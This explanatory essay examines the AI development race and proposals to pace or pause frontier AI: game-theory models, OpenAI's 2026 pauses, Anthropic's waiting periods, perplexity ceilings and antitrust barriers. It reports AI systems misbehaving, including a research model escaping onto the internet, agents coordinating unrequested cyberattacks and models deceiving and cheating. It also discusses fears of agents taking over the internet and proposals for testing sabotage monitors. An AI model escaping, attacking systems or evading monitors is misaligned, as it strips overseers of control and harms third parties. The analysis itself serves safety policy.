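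Competition with China is also a weak justification for a race among American companies. If Anthropic spent three months on extra safety work and OpenAI overtook it, the United States would still be ahead of China. Anthropic might reply that OpenAI is less careful, but every leading developer can say something similar about the others, and they can't all be the most careful.

### What caution costs

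Some precautions, such as OpenAI's costly monitoring, do slow a developer down. An approval process as slow as the FDA's, which takes about ten months for an ordinary new drug, would use up the entire lead Sacks described.

A short review before release shrinks a developer's lead much less than it appears to. If officials take a month to check every new model while the developer trains the next one, the whole release schedule moves back by a month, once. A seven-month lead becomes a six-month lead and stays there. But if the developer had to stop training for a month before every new model, and it trained two a year, it would lose two months every year and its lead would be gone in three and a half years. People who warn that "every month counts" rarely say which rule they mean.

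Other precautions lengthen the lead. Protecting model weights from theft keeps a dangerous model away from both criminals and competitors, and the measures that delayed Z.ai also serve both purposes.

Regulation can't explain why China has been catching up, since American developers had few binding duties while it happened. Marcus makes this point in *An open letter to David Sacks* and suggests working with China instead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, adds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation, but airlines competing on a route usually face similar rules, whereas Chinese developers wouldn't have to follow American rules at home.

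Even someone who accepts all four premises has to compare the danger that speed adds with the danger it avoids. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful American developer wins and 30% if a foreign developer wins, and rushing raises the American chance of winning from 60% to 80%. With caution, the overall risk is 18%. If rushing raises the risk from an American win to 20%, the overall risk rises to 22%. If it raises that risk only to 13%, the overall risk falls to about 16%. In this example, rushing makes catastrophe less likely only if the risk from an American win stays below 15%. Advocates of speed seldom estimate how much danger it adds, though their argument depends on that estimate at least as much as on the size of the lead.

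### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of the race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

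Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more to winning than skipping safety precautions does.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. They consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas with μ set to 1.5.

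| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity and extra teams both raise the risk in every column. But when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest of the three information conditions.

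A two-team race with an enmity of 1 shows why. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it with a level just under 0.2. That would give the follower nearly a 20% chance of success, and losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could catch up only by abandoning safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader that knew it was far ahead could choose a high safety level and still win, but on average the added danger in close races outweighs this benefit.

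Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and μ are both low, as the rows for an enmity of 0.5 show.

In July, after Kimi K3 ranked highly, Sacks again argued that "permissionless innovation" had won America the internet, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The model's result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities and doesn't justify hiding safety practices. According to a footnote in the paper, secrecy can damage the trust that teams need for an agreement. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or enmity, and real developers compete repeatedly while answering to laws and customers. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

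### Two developers and a choice

A simpler example shows how two developers can both rush even though both would prefer that neither did. Each chooses to be careful or fast. Winning safely is worth 100 to a developer, a rival's safe win is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if the winner was careful and 20% if it was fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time.

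If both are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40), or 68.6. If only one switches to fast, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 from winning and 0.1 × 0.98 × 40 from losing, a total of 75.9. The table gives the first developer's result before the second's.

| | Second is careful | Second is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 68.6 and 68.6 | 38.6 and 75.9 |
| **First is fast** | 75.9 and 38.6 | 56 and 56 |

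The first developer does better by rushing whatever the second does. If the second is careful, rushing gives the first 75.9 instead of 68.6, and if the second rushes, it gives 56 instead of 38.6. The second developer reasons in the same way, so both rush. Each ends up with 56 instead of the 68.6 it would have had if both had been careful, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 20%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer's reasoning is sound from its own point of view, so "our rival would have rushed anyway" can explain a decision without making it responsible. The public would have been better off if both had been careful, and it had no say in either choice.

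Now suppose a rival's safe win is worth 80, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the benefits. Two careful developers can expect 88.2 each, while one that switches to fast can expect only 79.8, so each does better to stay careful if the other does. This becomes true when a rival's safe win is worth about 59. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise of this kind, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start helping it.

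Better relations don't remove the danger. A developer that values a rival's win at 80 still does better by rushing if its competitor rushes (72 against 67.4). It should be careful only if it thinks there is at least about a 35% chance that the other will be careful too. It would have to value a rival's win at more than about 94 for caution to be the better choice whatever the competitor did. Two developers on fairly good terms could still race because neither could see what the other was doing, so evidence of a competitor's precautions may be as useful as goodwill.

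### Spending a lead on safety

The leader in the race could make time for safety without an agreement with anyone by getting well ahead, then doing safety work instead of building the next model. Marsh calls this plan "burn the lead". The American government would back a lead of at least a year, build the most capable systems that people could still control, and have those systems do alignment research before anyone went further. Bostrom similarly prefers reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly.

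The plan makes sense because a lead changes the leader's incentives. In the original example, where a rival's win is worth 40, suppose one developer has a lead so large that it beats a fast rival 99% of the time if it rushes and 80% of the time if it is careful. Rushing is then worth 79.5 and caution 84.8. Caution is in the leader's own interest as long as it leaves the leader with at least a 72% chance of winning. Safety researchers would also be working on the most advanced models available, and should learn more from them than from older ones.

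The United States has a lead of perhaps three to nine months, not a year, and it doesn't know exactly how long. If it planned on the average gap of seven months and used six, but its lead was really only four, it would fall behind. To get a year's lead first, it would have to race harder or hold its rivals back. As Marsh describes it, the plan includes sabotaging projects that won't cooperate, including Chinese ones. He thinks a race on these terms would be far worse than a deal.

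A single company can slow down for even less time, because it has to measure its lead from its nearest American competitor. Anthropic has promised to delay a very powerful model when no competitor is close to having one, which in effect means using its lead to slow down. In a close race, the company may never have to keep that promise.

Stopping while ahead is also hard, because each new model would help with safety research, so there would always be a respectable reason to build one more. The plan also relies on AI systems to do honest alignment research before anyone has shown that they are aligned, and a subtly misaligned model might be the worst possible choice for that job.

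Using part of a lead for caution is a better idea than these objections may make it seem. A country with a seven-month lead could use two months of it and still be five months ahead. If the new restrictions on chips and distillation do widen the gap to nine months, American developers will have gained time without slowing their own progress. They are currently free to use all of that time to go faster.

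### A single national project

The other option is to merge the American competitors. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the government could make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it should start one. The Defense Production Act might let a president control who gets the necessary computing power and require companies to accept government contracts. That could in effect ban frontier training outside the project without nationalising any company, although lawyers disagree about whether it would work.

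A national project would end the domestic race that no careful company can end by itself. A single decision to stop would apply to everyone. Intelligence agencies could help protect model weights from foreign governments, which RAND doubts any company can do alone. Elected officials would also take over the decisions about risk that private executives now make on everyone's behalf, and this would partly meet the demand for public consent.

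Whether the project would make a catastrophe less likely depends on how China responded. As a rough illustration, five teams in the racing model that know one another's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 face a 54% risk of catastrophe. Merging them into two national teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only to 52%, because the greater hostility cancels almost all the benefit of having fewer competitors. A programme whose stated purpose is to beat China would be unlikely to reduce that hostility.

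A single project would also concentrate a great deal of power. Marsh warns that a race makes it easier for a government's leaders to claim that they need exclusive access to the best models and that transparency would slow the country down. Outside assessors such as METR already struggle to publish what they learn from companies, and they would find it even harder to report on classified work. If the project's scientists misjudged a model, there might be no competing team with the knowledge to notice.

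Large projects are hard to stop, too. The United States started the original Manhattan Project mainly because it feared a German atomic bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protections against several of these dangers. Technical experts on a board created by Congress would have to approve the training of new models. The project would need a safety case before each stage, and both staff and leaders could call an emergency halt. Researchers could dissent anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings would travel on a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. That channel cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. She also wants the project's leaders to remain free to give up the race if they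 find that nobody can build AGI safely.

That last option is the most important and the hardest to protect. Congress can write a board's veto into law, but Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed how vulnerable its members could be. Without secure terms, they would be in a weak position to halt a project that the president had promised would beat China.

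## Pacing and pausing: alone, together, or by law

A company or country that decides to slow down still has to choose what to limit, and people use "pause" and "pacing" for at least four different choices.

One kind of pause stops a particular activity until researchers have a safeguard that works. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop some gene-splicing experiments, and most of the work resumed after scientists agreed on containment rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. A limit on the rate of growth lets developers keep improving their models, but only up to a set pace. A ceiling on capability forbids developers to go above a certain level until they meet some condition. A ban rules out a kind of system altogether.

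| | What triggers it | What ends it | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause until a safeguard works | An incident, or a test that reveals a dangerous ability | The safeguard passes a test set in advance | Assessors inside the company confirm that the work has stopped and test the safeguard |
| Limit on the rate of growth | Each new model | A regulator relaxes the limit as monitoring improves | Assessors measure each model on a shared scale and inspect records of its use |
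| Ceiling on capability | A model's score reaches the ceiling | Researchers reach a safety milestone, and the ceiling rises | An outside body scores every large model, including unreleased ones |
| Ban | A law or treaty takes effect | Repeal, or a condition such as scientific agreement that the system would be safe | Inspectors track chips and data centres, and staff can report violations |

A ban is the hardest to verify because inspectors have to rule out secret projects everywhere, whereas a few people with access to one company's records could confirm that it had paused.

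A pause can also end on a set date, which is simple to verify but doesn't ensure that anyone has solved the problem. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pause development at the critical threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, the first time it had paused development over safety.

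The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had already halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could restart. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Writing for a Chinese business news site, 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected new models soon and thought the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

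OpenAI tightened the containment and monitoring of its research models before reinforcement learning resumed. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI paused because a research model had escaped onto the internet, and it has since cut frontier training off from live internet access.

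OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it has not given a figure. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI still released a new flagship in November, so it could evidently bear the setback. But neither pause shows that a company would stop for six months before anything had gone wrong.

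Rivals had no obligation to follow. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although Claude models had also broken into outside systems. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. 刘 cites reports that its second-quarter revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter exceeded $11.5 billion.

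A company that pauses alone may not even gain trust. 刘 describes online commenters who asked what evidence would show that the new safeguards were good enough, and others who suspected that a lab could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run. Outsiders could not tell whether a pause was for safety or to cover for a poor result. The embedded assessors OpenAI admitted in November might be able to tell next time, if they can see which jobs have stopped and why.

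### Amodei's plan and Altman's reply

Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. That weekend, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about the need to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together on attacks that nobody had requested. He fears that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

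His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
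3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it for alignment, though he doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how this behaviour arises.

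Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially at the suggestion of the leading company. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not sacrifice their commercial position. He may still be sincere, and he has since asked for legislation, which would take the decision away from him. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to an agreement that the companies write themselves.

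Altman replied within days. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman named two outcomes to avoid: people losing control of the future to AI, and one company or country using AI to impose its views on everyone else. He agreed that pacing means accepting slower progress than a company could otherwise make, but not stopping. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. He thought companies could start work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and gave OpenAI's safety cases for major training runs as an example.

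Altman was right that a company can write a safety case or let in an auditor without anyone's permission. An agreement among rivals to delay their models is legally different. In September, neither man said what pace of development would be too fast.

### A waiting period of 14 days, or 90

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

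Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose less than five days. Under a 90-day rule, they would lose 30 days.

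The rule has a greater effect as AI research speeds up. If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, a chain of models that each improve the next can add at most four models a year, however fast they work. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the shorter period. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the slower speed to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the levels that worry him. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 90 days would add up to about a year and a half, within the "year or two" that Amodei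 wanted. The proposed law might therefore provide the time Amodei thinks necessary, but Anthropic's voluntary rule won't.

Either version needs a clear definition of the forbidden work. Anthropic promises not to use a new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future ones, but a tool the model writes for alignment researchers might also speed up capability research. Embedded assessors would have to read records of what the model did and track where its work was used.

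Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and was not responding to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei considers the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a failure, but Anthropic has not published a test that the model's security or alignment must pass before pretraining starts.

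### OpenAI's ceiling and how to measure it

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

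They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Suppose a model sees the first word of a four-word sentence and predicts the other three in turn, giving the correct words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, the same as if each probability had been 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

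Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. These small differences compound with each token. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the actual text of a 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

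Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of checking alignment to get worse. So he wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

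In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without a starting value, the limit forbids nothing today, and because it would rise with "confidence in safety", its level would depend on whose confidence counts. Pachocki's figures show that a concrete rule is possible, such as allowing no score below 0.70 until outsiders confirm that a new monitor works. But he said only that he expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.7, and did not propose a limit there.

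Perplexity also has technical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second appears much closer to the limit. An outside body could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same secret text.

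A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but he described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a ceiling on pretraining would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 against o3's 149.

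Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, the great powers competed in building cruisers instead, and a second treaty had to limit those in 1930.

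Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This set of measures is better, but the last two are much harder to standardise than a prediction score. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as ordinary performance scores.

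None of these numbers directly measures ability "relative to people". Small language models overtook people at guessing the next token years ago, so a perplexity score can't show how far a model's judgement exceeds a person's. How much smarter than people AI should be is also a political choice, which Altman and Brockman say belongs to society.

### When cooperation may be illegal

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to wait for one another, they might break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal, or "illegal per se". They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

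Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust claim than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. Competitors can't justify an agreement to stop competing by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would have to make a similar argument about a race.

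Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, days after the companies' leaders endorsed slowing down. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers consider the leaders' public statements an illegal agreement. The statements alone may not prove an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show that they agreed to it. The suit could still discourage the companies from talking, since private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses.

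Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was discussing. Cooperation short of a pause is easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how policy could allow joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources.

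An article in Lawfare recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors in February 2026. In response, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. By that standard, companies should be able to test one another's models. A joint pause would be harder to defend, because its purpose is to slow innovation.

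Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Their caution is sensible, since companies could use a broad exemption to divide up customers while claiming to act for safety. But guidance binds only the agencies, so subscribers could still sue. Companies that want a firm agreement need stronger legal protection. The Defense Production Act already provides one possible route, by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

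Two other options carry less legal risk. Each company can set and publish its own limit, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law that orders everyone to slow down, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary. The courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the result would reduce competition.

### Limits by law

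The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to such an order. It would let CAISI limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development. The agency would have to choose a measure of capabilities, and Kaplan's figures show how much the limit's effect would depend on that choice. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025, had about the same pretraining loss, so measuring by loss would have shown no growth. On Anthropic's scale of general ability, o3 scored 22 points higher. Under a limit of 10 points a year, that improvement would have taken more than two years instead of 11 months.

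Computing power would be an even worse basis for the limit. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A speed limit that started at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold already used in law, would have missed most of them, including some that advanced the frontier. The same article describes three unreleased Claude models, and the one from November is clearly more capable than any that Anthropic sells, so the limit has to cover internal models too.

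Human oversight limits how fast AI research can go if regulators take it seriously. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and a person needs five minutes to understand each one. Checking a day's proposals would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the agents become ten times as productive, the company must hire ten times as many reviewers, let the proposals pile up, or have people approve work they haven't understood, which a badly written law would allow.

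OpenAI supports legal limits in principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He argues that a developer that can't meet a safety standard without slowing down should slow down. This position is in tension with OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which would give the government's testers no power to block a release.

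Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a pause and a ban on superintelligence. He was already threatening action in the Senate in August, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). His position follows from taking the companies' warnings literally. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a law against building one forbids only what no responsible developer would do yet. But the limit is hard to define, because a developer can reach superintelligence gradually and may learn that a model is superintelligent only after training it. An enforceable ban would have to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier, such as fully automated AI research or training beyond a certain score.

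### Objections to slowing down

Progress in chips and training methods would continue during a pause, so critics fear a sudden jump when it ends. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, a developer that resumes after two years can train a model with four times as much as before, without first building the intermediate model that might have revealed a problem. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would also give labs time to find better training methods. The simplest remedy is to restart in stages and limit growth after the pause, so that developers have to test each step. A continuous speed limit lets less unused progress build up than a complete stop, provided that it covers every way of making a model more capable.

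Slowing down also delays benefits, which is the basis of Bostrom's argument about daily deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of limits can reply that patients would still benefit from existing models, and that a ceiling on general systems need not cover a specialised program for finding drugs. Those exceptions reduce the loss but can't remove it if the most valuable discoveries require the systems that a law forbids. A long ban is therefore much harder to justify than a delay with a definite safety purpose.

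The objection about rivals abroad depends on how long the delay lasts. An American lead of about seven months could absorb the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next model, but not an indefinite ban that China ignored. Amodei wants Washington to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can help prevent misunderstandings but can't verify a ban. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months, in a data centre smaller than many ordinary commercial ones. So inspectors would need access to records of what the chips were doing, which neither country has offered the other.

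Finally, critics ask when a pause would end. With no exit condition, a temporary pause might last for decades, or a company might abandon it the first time a competitor got ahead. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2025, proposes a ban that would be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Engineers can't work toward that exit condition, because nobody has specified how many scientists must agree or what evidence should persuade them.

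Pachocki's idea of tying a limit to better monitoring is more practical. Outside assessors could, for example, hide 300 acts of sabotage among a model's ordinary work and require the monitor to catch every one. If it did, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar acts. They would have to change the examples each time and guard against models that recognise the test. Congress could also make the limit lapse after, say, two years unless members voted to renew it. Developers would then know what they had to prove, and Congress would have to decide openly what to do if nobody had proved it by then.
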